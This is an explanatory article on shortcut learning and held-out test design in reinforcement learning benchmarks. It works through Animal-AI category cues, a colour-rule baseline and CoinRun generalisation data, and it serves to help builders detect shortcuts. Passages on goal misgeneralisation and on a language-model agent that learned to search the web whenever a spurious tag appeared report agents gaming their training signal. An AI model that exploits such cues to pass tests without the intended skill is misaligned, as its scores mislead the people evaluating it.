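# Shortcut learning and held-out test design in reinforcement learning benchmarks

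## What a shortcut is and what a held-out test measures

Shortcut learning happens when a learning system gets the right answers by relying on an incidental feature of its examples, and so fails once that feature stops going with the right answer. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent with a shortcut can score highly on a benchmark without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. A held-out test, which uses material the agent never trained on, can expose the shortcut, but only if the incidental feature no longer goes with the right answer in that material.

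*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case of shortcut learning in animals, in which rats learned to find their way through a complex maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats' apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, so it is an illustration rather than evidence. It shows how a learner can succeed at a task while observers misunderstand how, and how changing the test can reveal the mistake.

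Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Some rules that solve the training examples fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on those new examples too, and fails only after a distribution shift, when the test examples come from a different process than the training examples. The intended solution still works after the shift.

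Their toy example is a small neural network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). The experimenters meant the network to use shape, but it could not have worked that out from those pictures, and more testing on similar pictures would not have revealed which rule it had learned.

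### Agents, levels and test categories

An agent repeatedly receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment, the simulated world around it, then produces a reward and the next observation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from observations, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Designers usually discount later rewards a little. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple teaching maze in which the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps therefore scores about 0.84 to 0.86. It would score the same whether it had worked out the route from the walls or memorized the turns.

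Many environments are collections of levels, each an instance of the task with its own layout, objects and appearance. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games from OpenAI, a single number determines each level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual protocol as training on 200 levels and testing on the full range that the generator can produce.

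Some benchmarks also sort their tests into categories, each meant to measure one skill. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016) has four classes of random maze. In the simplest, the agent earns 1 for visiting a blue block and loses 1 for visiting a red one; elsewhere it has to remember an indicator while it searches for the goal. The agents trained on 1,000 maps and were then tested on 1,000 unseen maps of the same sizes and 1,000 larger ones. Separate scores for each category are more informative than a single total, since a reader can see, for example, that an agent searches well but remembers badly. However, sorting the tests makes another shortcut possible. If every memory maze happened to have grey walls, an agent could recognise the category by the walls and run a routine that suits it.

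### Task, cue and policy in symbols

Grey walls, paint smell and picture location are all cues. A cue is an observable feature that correlates with the right behaviour, or with the test category, in training but does not make the behaviour right. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact formal version of this definition, which a made-up arena can illustrate.

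In a hypothetical task, a walled square contains a green ball and a yellow ball in random places. At the start of each episode the agent receives the word "green" or "yellow", and it earns a reward for touching that ball first. The builder made the "green" levels and the "yellow" levels in two batches, and accidentally gave one batch a blue floor and the other a grey one.

- $T$ is the task, here the word.
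- $U$ is the visual information that the agent needs to carry the task out: where the balls and walls are.
- $Z$ is the irrelevant cue, the colour of the floor.
- $A$ is the action, a turn or a step.

The agent observes only $X = (U, Z)$. The problem arises when $T$ and $Z$ are statistically dependent in training, which Gerigk and colleagues write as $I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0$. Mutual information, $I$, is how much knowing the floor colour reduces uncertainty about the word. When the two words are equally common, it is 1 bit if the floor always matches the word, about 0.53 bits if it matches nine times in ten, and zero if the builder picks the floor by coin toss.

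The intended policy, $\pi_{\text{intended}}(A \mid U, T)$, depends on the scene and the word. The shortcut policy, $\pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A \mid U, Z)$, depends on the scene and the floor colour instead. If the floor colour always matches the word in training, the two policies can choose the same actions on every training level and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the intended policy. If they match nine times in ten, the shortcut policy fetches the wrong ball in a tenth of episodes. The intended policy then earns more reward, but the difference may be too small to make the agent learn it if words are much harder to learn than floor colours. When the word that came with a grey floor in training appears with a blue one, the shortcut policy goes to the wrong ball every time.

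Gerigk and colleagues wrote this definition for robot policies that learn from demonstrations. Those policies sometimes responded to the camera angle or the background instead of the instruction. The definition also applies to agents that learn from reward, since it concerns only what the actions depend on. But many reinforcement learning arenas give no instruction, so $T$ is what the level demands, and the agent has to work it out from the scene. The builder must then decide which parts of the scene are legitimate evidence. If the floor colour were the *only* sign of which ball gives a reward, reading it would be the task rather than a shortcut.

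### Three failures and how they look in scores

An agent can do well in training and still lack the skill in several ways, and they leave different traces.

The crudest shortcut is memorising levels. An agent that practises enough on fifty arenas can learn a route for each one. It then scores high on the training levels and low on new levels from the same generator, and the difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap. Kirk and colleagues warn against reading the gap alone, because an agent that acts at random on both sets of levels has a gap of zero.

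*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested how far agents can memorise by multiplying rewards by random numbers between −1 and 1, fixed for each starting state. The random numbers had no pattern, so agents could only memorise them. Agents with a single starting state did this easily. With 100 starting states it was much harder, and the agents concentrated on whatever true reward signal was left. In some settings they still memorised the training rewards perfectly and could not generalise to the test set.

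An agent that reads the answer or the test category from a cue is harder to detect. If the cue is reliable in every level the generator produces, as the floor colour is in the arena, the agent also passes new levels, and the gap between training and held-out scores stays near zero. The score drops only on levels built so that the cue no longer predicts the answer or category.

In real cases, relying on a cue and memorising levels can work together. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents playing the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They mapped which pixels mattered to the policy and found that an agent relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer in the corner. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen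 levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, against a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The agent could use the timer to tell how far along a familiar level it was, but this didn't help on an unfamiliar one, so testing on ordinary unseen levels was enough to show some of the damage.

At the other extreme, an agent can learn a shortcut that barely changes its score. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. Every factual question carried a tag that imitated a web-index label, so the tag in effect identified the factual questions, and the agent learned to use it that way. When the researchers added the tag to school mathematics problems from a different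 set, the share of problems on which the agent searched rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, since an agent can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. With another cue, an instruction about answer format, searches rose by only 9.5 percentage points but accuracy fell by 11.8 points. The final score is evidently a poor guide to how much an agent relies on a shortcut.

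Capable agents can learn shortcuts too. In the same experiments, the shortcut formed only for web search, which the agent had learned to use well. Code-flavoured tags on the mathematics problems led to almost no needless code on the factual questions, and the agent had made little progress on that mathematics in training. The wording of the cue also mattered, since code-flavoured tags on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points.

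Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one after a distribution shift. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a failure of capability, where the agent stops doing anything sensible. Under the paper's formal test, the agent must get low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour $\tau$ must satisfy, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. This means the behaviour is more probable if it comes from an agent optimising some reward than if it comes from a policy that optimises nothing.

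Reward alone cannot distinguish an agent that lacks skill from one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. In one game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, an agent that died on the way and an agent that ran skilfully past the coin to the end wall both scored zero. The researchers therefore had to count deaths and stuck agents separately from arrivals without the coin. Even with these counts, they had to infer the agent's goal, because its behaviour was consistent with both running right and heading for the tall wall at the end. It took further experiments to favour running right as the explanation.

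| Failure | Training levels | New levels, same generator | Levels that break the link between cue and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising levels | High | Low | Low |
| Reading the answer or category from a cue | High | Usually high | Low, or hardly changed if the cue affects only intermediate steps |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | High | Low reward, skilful behaviour |

The last two rows overlap. An agent that relies on the floor as a cue and goes directly to the yellow ball when told "green" belongs in both. "Cue" describes what the policy depends on, and "goal misgeneralisation" describes what the agent does when that cue is misleading.

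### Why agents trained and tested in the same place

All of this assumes separate training and test levels, which reinforcement learning mostly did not use for a long time. Kirk and colleagues point to two of the field's most popular benchmarks, the Atari console games and MuJoCo's simulated robots, which test a policy in the same environment it trained in.

Researchers had reasons to test agents in the same environment they trained in. Much of the early work asked how quickly an algorithm learns, which can be measured with a learning curve from a single environment. Simulators could also generate new episodes for every evaluation, so the usual machine learning worry about overfitting to a fixed data set did not seem to apply.

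In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warned of evaluation overfitting, in which an algorithm performs well in an evaluation but not across the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation is supposed to represent. They separate two cases. In data overfitting, the *learned function*, such as an agent's policy, fits too closely to the data it saw. In environment overfitting, the *learning algorithm* fits too closely to the benchmark because its designers try many settings on it and keep those that score best. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single rat and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. In these terms, data overfitting is like one rat learning a particular maze, while environment overfitting is like breeding rats that do well in that maze.

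The extreme case is a program for Mountain Car, a standard exercise with a weak car and a steep hill, that contains the best policy from the start. It beats every competitor that learns. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that ordinary tuning is a milder form of the same thing, since it passes problem-specific information to the algorithm before the official trials begin. Whiteson and colleagues model a self-interested designer so that the evaluation will hold up even against one, not because they assume bad faith.

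Their remedy is to draw many environments from a stated distribution and test on new draws. To demonstrate this, they compared a method that works out the range of its sensor readings with one that uses a single range wide enough for every environment. They tried 3,024 configurations of each method on 25 environments and ran the best configuration of each on 100 new ones. The self-adjusting method did better on all three families of task, and performed about as well as a "cheater" that was given the true ranges. It would have had no advantage in a single environment, because the designer could have found the range by experiment. They acknowledge that they built the comparison to favour adaptation, so it shows only that such an evaluation can detect an advantage that testing in a single environment would miss.

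Reinforcement learning agents can overfit when they train on a finite set of levels and must then play others. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) found that agents overfitted even to thousands of levels of a platform game. Whiteson and colleagues had argued in 2011 that data overfitting was typically no concern in reinforcement learning, which is reasonable when fresh episodes cover everything the agent is meant to handle. Benchmark builders now have to consider both agents that overfit to their training levels and researchers who overfit their methods to the benchmark.

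Whiteson and colleagues also distinguish overfitting from fitting, which means specialising to the target distribution itself and is always desirable. The distinction applies to shortcuts as well as to tuning. If every arena the agent will ever meet pairs blue floors with green balls, an agent that relies on floor colour is fitting the target distribution. Whether floor colour belongs in $U$ or in $Z$ depends on the range of arenas the score is supposed to represent, so the builder has to settle that range before choosing which levels to hold out.

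## Checking whether a test's category shows in what the agent sees

After a builder decides which arenas a score should represent, the next step is to look for features that reveal a test's category. For example, if every memory maze had grey walls, the walls would reveal the category. Much of this check needs no trained agent, so the builder can do it before releasing the benchmark.

The Animal-AI battery is a good example because some of its categories have distinctive visible features, even though its designers were already worried about shortcuts. The designers were computer scientists and specialists in animal cognition, and they borrowed their method from comparative psychology. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) lists the precautions taken in animal experiments. Experimenters remove or control any cue, such as an odour trail in a maze, that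 would let the animal succeed without the skill being tested. They test the same skill in several set-ups, so that a memorised series of movements won't work, and they often count only the animal's first encounter with a new apparatus. Crosby and colleagues complain that AI tests tend to let agents practise the tested task over many episodes, which makes shortcuts easier.

### The battery and the 2019 competition

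Every test takes place in a small square arena with a tiled floor and a wooden fence, inside a 3D simulator with simple physics. The agent is a ball that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes its input as a grid of pixels from a single camera, plus its own speed. Green and yellow spheres are food and give a reward. Red spheres and red or orange patches of floor give penalties, and each time step adds a small penalty. The agent passes a test if its final total reward is above a threshold, which usually means collecting as much food as possible within the time limit.

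The battery has 300 tasks with three variants each, for a total of 900 levels. The variants of a task differ in details such as the agent's starting position or the size of the food.

Sixty teams spent four months training agents for the first competition, the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019. They could build any training arenas, but the tests stayed hidden, and a private server reported only how many tests a submitted agent had passed. Most teams used reinforcement learning with neural networks. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, trained an agent in hand-designed arenas, watched where it failed on his own tests, changed the arenas and rewards, and trained it again. He added a small reward for upward speed, which made the agent seek out ramps.

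The competition sorted the tasks into ten categories of 30: basic food retrieval, preferences, obstacles, avoidance, spatial reasoning, robustness, internal models, object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight), numerosity and causal reasoning. In the 2020 paper, Crosby and colleagues regrouped the same tasks into 12 categories of 27 to 162 levels each. Most of these categories correspond to a type of animal experiment.

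Whether a feature reveals a test's category depends on how the tests are sorted. The competition's "preferences" category contained both Y-mazes, where the agent chooses between two visible arms, and delayed gratification tests, where it must pass up food now to get more later. A feature that distinguished these two kinds of test did not reveal which of the competition's ten categories a test belonged to, but it could identify a category once the tests were regrouped into 12. A builder who reports scores under two sortings therefore has to check for such features under both.

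### Features that could reveal a category

The designers kept colours consistent to make the tests easier. Immovable walls are grey, ramps are pink, and every other kind of object has a fixed appearance. An agent can so learn once what a ramp looks like, but it can also learn to associate pink with climbing, or learn that a pink patch in the first frame means the test is in a category that uses ramps.

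The color blue is associated with categories built around a choice. Animal experimenters often force a choice by stopping the trial once the animal has picked an option, but the simulator has no experimenter to do this. The designers instead start the agent on a blue platform, which it can roll off but not climb back onto. Numerosity, for instance, uses these platforms to make the agent commit to one side when it has to choose the side with more food.

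Tests in the "weak generalisation" category (called "robustness" in the competition) are earlier tests with the colours of objects changed or a surprise added, such as a wall that serves as a roof. They are meant to catch agents that depend on familiar colours. But colours are fixed in the rest of the battery, so an unfamiliar colour also identifies a test as belonging to this category.

In the "internal models" category, the lights go on and off at intervals or go out for good after a while, and the agent has to remember the layout to find its way in the dark. The simulator creates the darkness by sending the agent a black image. Darkness is a conspicuous but imperfect sign of this category. *The Animal-AI Environment* by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), a later paper with the same title as Beyret's, shows an object permanence task in which the lights also go out, while the food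 rolls behind a wall.

Some cues to a test's category are harder to spot because they aren't in the image. The penalty for each time step is 1 divided by the number of steps allowed, so an agent that receives its reward as an input could work out the time limit from its first move. If the builder gave one category shorter limits than the others, the time limit would also be a cue.

Crosby and colleagues did not test whether agents used any of these features to recognise a category. During the competition, agents could not learn such cues from the test levels because nobody could train on them. An agent could still have learned similar cues from its own training arenas, for example if its team built all the dark arenas in the same way. The designers published all 900 levels after the competition, so an agent trained since then could have learned the cues directly from them.

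A later analysis of the competition, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023), estimated the abilities of 68 entrants from each agent's pattern of passes and failures on 69 simple tests. The model used the food's size and distance, whether it lay to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. For each agent, it inferred a navigation ability, a visual ability, a preference for one side, and a level of unexplained noise. The model did not include colour, lighting or category, so the analysis does not show whether agents relied on them.

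The method could include them, since Burden and colleagues allow for biases towards apparently irrelevant features such as colour. A researcher could record whether each level had unusual colours or periods of darkness, add a term for the agent's response to them, and estimate it alongside the agent's abilities. The estimate would be meaningful only if the battery contained easy and hard levels both with and without the feature. Otherwise the researcher couldn't tell whether an agent did badly on dark levels because of the darkness or because of their layouts.

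### Running the check

The builder first makes a table with one row for each feature the agent can observe and one column for each category, then counts how often each feature occurs in each category. In Animal-AI, a script can do most of the counting because a text file specifies the objects, positions, colours and lighting of each level. If a feature is equally common in every category, the agent can't infer the category from that feature alone.

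A table only covers features that somebody thought to list. To find others, the builder can train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the category from what the agent observes. It is best to start with very little information, such as the average red, green and blue of the first frame, and then try the whole frame and the first few seconds. If these three averages are enough to predict the category, the paint reveals it. If the classifier needs the whole frame, it may be recognising barriers or boxes that belong to the test. Tests in which the lights go out later need frames from further into the episode. The builder should collect these frames with the same simple agent in every category, so that differences in camera movement don't reveal the category.

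All three variants of a task must go on the same side of the classifier's training and test split, or the classifier may succeed by recognising the task rather than its category. The accuracy expected from guessing also depends on the sizes of the categories. Guessing among the competition's ten equal categories is right 10% of the time, but with the 12 unequal ones, always answering "introductory" is right 18% of the time, because 162 of the 900 levels are introductory.

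An invented example shows how much a single mark can reveal. Suppose a battery has four equally common categories, and the lights go out in every test of one category, memory, and in no others. Let $C$ be the category and $Z$ the lighting. Before seeing anything, the agent's uncertainty about the category is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A quarter of the tests are dark, and in those it is certain. In the other three quarters, three categories remain possible. The information in the mark is

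$$I(C;Z) = 2 - \left(\tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac34 \times \log_2 3\right) \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

Without the mark, a guesser names the right category 25% of the time. With it, the guesser is always right on dark tests and right a third of the time on the others, so overall accuracy is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = 50\%$. More generally, when perfect marks identify $k$ of $n$ equally common categories, with $k < n$, accuracy rises from $1/n$ to $(k+1)/n$. If darkness and odd colours were perfect marks of two of the competition's ten categories, they would raise accuracy from 10% to 30%.

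A mark can carry less information about a test's category without lowering the best guesser's accuracy. Suppose the lights also go out in a tenth of the tests of a second category, roughly as in the object permanence task. The mark then carries about 0.73 bits instead of 0.81, but the best guesser is still right half the time. The overall accuracy also doesn't show that the guesser recognises one category far better than the rest, so the builder should check the classifier's accuracy on each category separately.

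How the mark affects the scores depends on whether an agent can exploit it. Suppose an agent passes 20% of the tests in every category of the invented battery. It then learns to keep rolling forwards when the screen goes black, which passes 60% of the dark tests because the food often lies straight ahead. Its overall score rises only from 20% to 30%, but its score in the memory category triples, and anyone reading the results by category will conclude that it is good at remembering layouts.

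A classifier can show that observations reveal a test's category, but not that any agent uses this information. The next step is to test an agent that receives only the cue. In the invented battery, its only input would be one bit indicating whether the image is black. If this agent passes far more memory tests than an agent with no input, the cue is enough to earn reward without remembering anything. The experiment in which an agent learned *Sonic* levels from the scoreboard alone is a test of this kind. The comparison with a no-input agent matters because some levels are so easy that an agent can pass them by rolling forwards, whatever it sees.

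The last step is to take a normally trained agent, mask the cue and test the agent again. A builder might repaint the blue platforms grey, or restore the usual colours in the recoloured tests. In a preprint of the 2025 paper, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that generates variants of a task with random colours, and suggest using it to see whether agents react to changes that shouldn't matter. The software lets a builder give walls, ramps and opaque tunnels any colour, but not boxes or other movable objects, so masking those means editing the image or altering the simulator.

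If the score drops after masking, the agent may have relied on the cue, or the repainted arena may look strange to it. To distinguish these, the builder can repaint something unrelated to any category by a similar amount and compare the scores. Darkness is harder to mask, because turning on the lights in an internal models test removes the thing it tests. The builder can instead add dark periods to the other categories, so that darkness no longer identifies one of them.

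### What a simple colour rule can pass

One experiment in the 2020 paper comes close to a cue-only test. Crosby and colleagues hand-coded a simple program that adds up the colours on the left and right sides of the image, then steers towards food and away from penalties. It doesn't learn, and its rule doesn't require it to count, plan or understand how objects move. The table gives the percentage of tests it passed in each category, beside the scores of the entrants that beat it overall. The best score in each row is the highest that any of those entrants reached in that category, so the best scores in different rows can come from different agents.

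| Category | Levels | Colour rule | Entrants' mean | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | 69 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
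| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | 90 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Weak generalisation | 90 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Internal models | 90 | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

The rule doesn't use a category cue, because the colour of food is legitimate evidence in every test. Its score instead measures how much of a category an agent can pass without the skill the category is named after. Only performance above that level can count as evidence of the skill.

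The floor means different things in different categories. In a Y-maze, the agent sees two options and should take the better one. Comparing the colours on the two sides is close to what the test requires, so a floor of 72.5% is not a serious problem. The floor is more of a problem in numerosity, which is supposed to test whether an agent can tell which side has more food. More food usually means more yellow pixels, and the rule passes 41.1% of the tests by adding up colours. The entrants averaged 40.7%, so we can't conclude from these scores alone that a typical entrant did more than compare areas of colour.

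The rule also passed 26 of the 90 internal models tests (28.9%). It steers by the current picture and can't remember an arena in the dark, so it must have passed those tests by other means, such as reaching the food while the lights were on. A builder who wanted every test in the category to require memory could use this result to choose which tests to redesign.

The rule scored zero on detours, where the food sits behind a barrier or inside a transparent cylinder and an agent that heads straight for it gets stuck. It also scored zero on object permanence and spatial elimination, where the food is out of sight. The entrants' modest scores in these categories are therefore better evidence of some ability than their higher scores on numerosity. But the categories may still allow shortcuts, since another simple rule might do better. An agent that always climbs the nearest ramp could pass any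 test where the food is at the top without working out why the ramp is useful. Makoviichuk's reward for upward speed encouraged a similar habit, though the category scores don't show how much it helped.

The strangest row is support and gravity, which tests agents with food that rests on other objects or falls. The entrants did clearly worse than the colour rule here, even though the average covers only those that beat the rule overall. The category is small, so the difference is only about three levels, with the rule scoring 11 out of 27 and the average entrant a little over eight. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many didn't recognise food in the top half of their view. They suggest that the agents had trained mainly with food on the ground, and so had never learned that food is worth getting wherever it appears.

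If they are right, the agents had learned to go to food low in the picture, a location shortcut like the one learned by the network that sorted stars and moons. The colour rule adds up each side of the image from top to bottom, so the food's height makes no difference to it. The low scores in this category would then be very weak evidence about whether the agents understood gravity. This explanation is still a conjecture, but training the same agents with food at different heights would be a simple way to test it.

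### Does an agent need to know which test it faces?

A reasonable objection to this check is that an agent should recognise what kind of test it is in. An agent that treats a detour like an open field will run into the barrier. Animals and people also use their surroundings to decide what to do, and it would be odd to call that cheating.

The principle of unchanged optimality helps to separate legitimate information from incidental marks. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal on every training, validation and test level. If $\theta$ stands for the settings of a level and $R_\theta(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ on it, there should be some $\pi^*$ such that

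$$R_\theta(\pi^*) = \max_\pi R_\theta(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The agent must receive whatever information it needs to choose the best action. Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot that observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. If the benchmark changes gravity from level to level, the best movement changes too, but a single observation looks the same under strong and weak gravity, so no policy that reacts only to the current observation can be optimal under both. The builder could fix this by adding the strength of gravity to the observation, or by giving the agent a memory so that it can infer gravity from how its body has been moving. Putting a new texture on the walls of a game doesn't require any extra information, because the best action stays the same.

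For each mark in the table, the builder can therefore ask whether changing only that feature would change the best action. Changing the colour of food in Animal-AI would, because green food ends the episode, while yellow food ends it only if it is the last piece. An agent that wants both has to take the yellow first. The wall colours in the weak generalisation tests don't affect the best action, since Beyret and colleagues describe those tests as superficially different versions with the same solutions. An agent that uses an odd wall colour to recognise the category is therefore relying on an incidental mark.

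Blue platforms are an intermediate case. The agent needs to know that it can't climb back up, and the designers use blue to show this. If the platform were grey, the best action would be the same, but the agent would have to judge by eye, from the platform's height, that it can't climb back up. Whether blue counts as fair information depends on whether the test is meant to include that judgement.

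An agent can draw both a legitimate and an illegitimate conclusion from darkness. When the lights go out, the food stays where it was, but the agent can no longer see it. A policy with no memory lacks the information it needs, so its low score in this category doesn't reflect a poor model of the arena. Makoviichuk's agent had memory, a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. Such an agent can legitimately learn to rely on what it saw earlier when the screen is black. It shouldn't learn that a black screen means food is usually behind the left-hand wall, which would work only if the dark levels happened to share a layout. The table should therefore also record where the food is in dark and light levels.

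The principle only partly protects against shortcuts. Including $\theta$ in the observation satisfies it, but also lets the agent look up the settings and pick a matching routine. With a label naming the category, the optimal policy could similarly be a separate routine for each category. Even when one policy is optimal on all levels, training may not find it, because Irpan and Song note that a policy can earn the maximum reward on the training levels and still fall short on the full range. They also assume that training and test levels come from the same distribution, which was not true of the Animal-AI competition, where each team built its own training arenas.

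The objection is right that an agent must recognise its situation. In a good battery, it would do so from the barrier, the ramp and the food, and it would use the same evidence in an arena that belonged to no category.

### Agents on the battery since 2019

Once the tests were public, the meaning of a category score depended on what the agent had trained on. Beyret and colleagues had anticipated this and urged anyone using the tests to disclose their training set-up. They also ran a small experiment to illustrate the problem, comparing training on random mazes of a single type, a two-by-two grid of rooms, with training on arenas that had more and more randomly placed walls but no mazes. Both used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same settings. They then tested the best agent from each kind of training on four types of maze.

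| Success rate | Two-by-two | Three-by-three | Scrambled | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two-by-two mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Trained on random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

A battery with only two-by-two mazes would have shown a huge difference in navigation between these agents, but on circular mazes they were almost equal. Beyret and colleagues emphasise how much the maze-trained agent's performance fell as the mazes became less familiar, and how much steadier the other agent was. But the maze-trained agent still did at least slightly better on every type of maze. The experiment therefore supports the claim that practice on a category inflates the score for that category, but it doesn't show that varied training made the other agent a better navigator.

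Voudouris and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed later results together with the third version of the environment. They trained two agents on the battery itself, one with PPO and one with Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that also learns a model of its surroundings. Training began with one variant of each food retrieval task, added one category at a time, and ended with one variant of each of the 300 tasks, over 25 million steps in total. They then tested both agents on all 900 levels. The agents had trained on a third of these, and the rest were other variants of the same tasks. Any link between a category and its colours or lighting would probably have carried over from the training variants to the others.

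Even with this advantage the agents did poorly. Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition and PPO 61st, one place below an agent that chose its actions at random. A hand-coded agent that steered by distance sensors would have come 27th. The two best entrants from 2019, Makoviichuk's *Trrrrr* and an agent called *ironbar*, did better than all of these without training on the tests. Both used customised versions of PPO and trained in arenas their developers had designed.

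These results suggest that the battery's category cues were not enough for a weak agent to score well, but a stronger agent might still use them. PPO barely learned the tasks, and in the web-search experiment, agents formed a shortcut only around a tool they had learned to use well. Voudouris and colleagues expect that more training and a better choice of training levels could raise the scores. Researchers have also begun to run language models in the arena, which raises the separate question of what those models have read about it.

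For comparison, the researchers used data from 59 children aged six to ten, who had each played four tasks from every category. In their statistical model, the children's odds of passing a test were 47 times those of the random agent. The two best entrants from 2019 each had odds about 22 times the random agent's, and Dreamer-v3 and the hand-coded agent had odds between six and seven times as high as the random agent's. PPO was not distinguishable from random. The children also struggled with numerosity, causal reasoning and object permanence, although Beyret and colleagues had put human performance at close to 100%.

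In the same model, the odds of passing across all participants were about 1.8 times higher in the category with changed colours than in basic food retrieval. This doesn't isolate the effect of colour, because the recoloured tests also differ from the easy ones in layout and difficulty. The 2019 entrants had shown the opposite pattern, which is what one would expect if unfamiliar colours confused agents. They averaged 61.0% on introductory tests and 35.0% on weak generalisation. But the two comparisons group the easy tests differently, and the later one combines children, random behaviour and several kinds of agent. To measure the effect of colour, a researcher would have to run the same agent through the same layouts in both the usual and the changed colours.

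## Splitting levels into a training set and a test set

Besides looking for category marks, the builder has to test the agent on levels it hasn't trained on, to check whether it has merely memorised its training levels. In a hand-made battery, every level kept for testing is one fewer to train on. A level generator avoids this problem because it makes a complete level from each number, or seed, it receives. The builder can use one range of seeds for training and another for testing. For example, the Procgen experiments in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) use seeds 0 to 199 for training and all seeds from 200 upwards for testing.

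Suppose the generator draws a level's settings $\theta$ from a distribution $\Theta$, and $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ on that level. For an agent that trained on levels $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, Song and colleagues write the generalisation gap as

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta}\left[R_\theta(\pi)\right].$$

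Researchers have to estimate the second term, the average over all levels the generator can produce, by running the agent on a sample of $m$ new levels. The full distribution includes the training levels, but this hardly matters when the generator is large. The platform game CoinRun has $2^{32}$ seeds, so a randomly drawn level has about a one in nine million chance of being one of 500 training levels.

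### How many levels CoinRun agents needed

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun in 2018 to measure this gap. The character starts at the far left of each level and the coin lies at the far right, with pits, saws and moving enemies in between. The coin is the only source of reward, and colliding with any obstacle ends the level. For each seed, the generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the level's length and number of obstacles.

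The researchers trained agents on eight sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and gave a ninth agent a newly drawn level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so an agent with fewer levels saw each one more often. The researchers ran the experiment five times with new training sets and scored each agent over 10,000 episodes. They also compared Nature-CNN, a three-layer neural network from earlier work on Atari games, with the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

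| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
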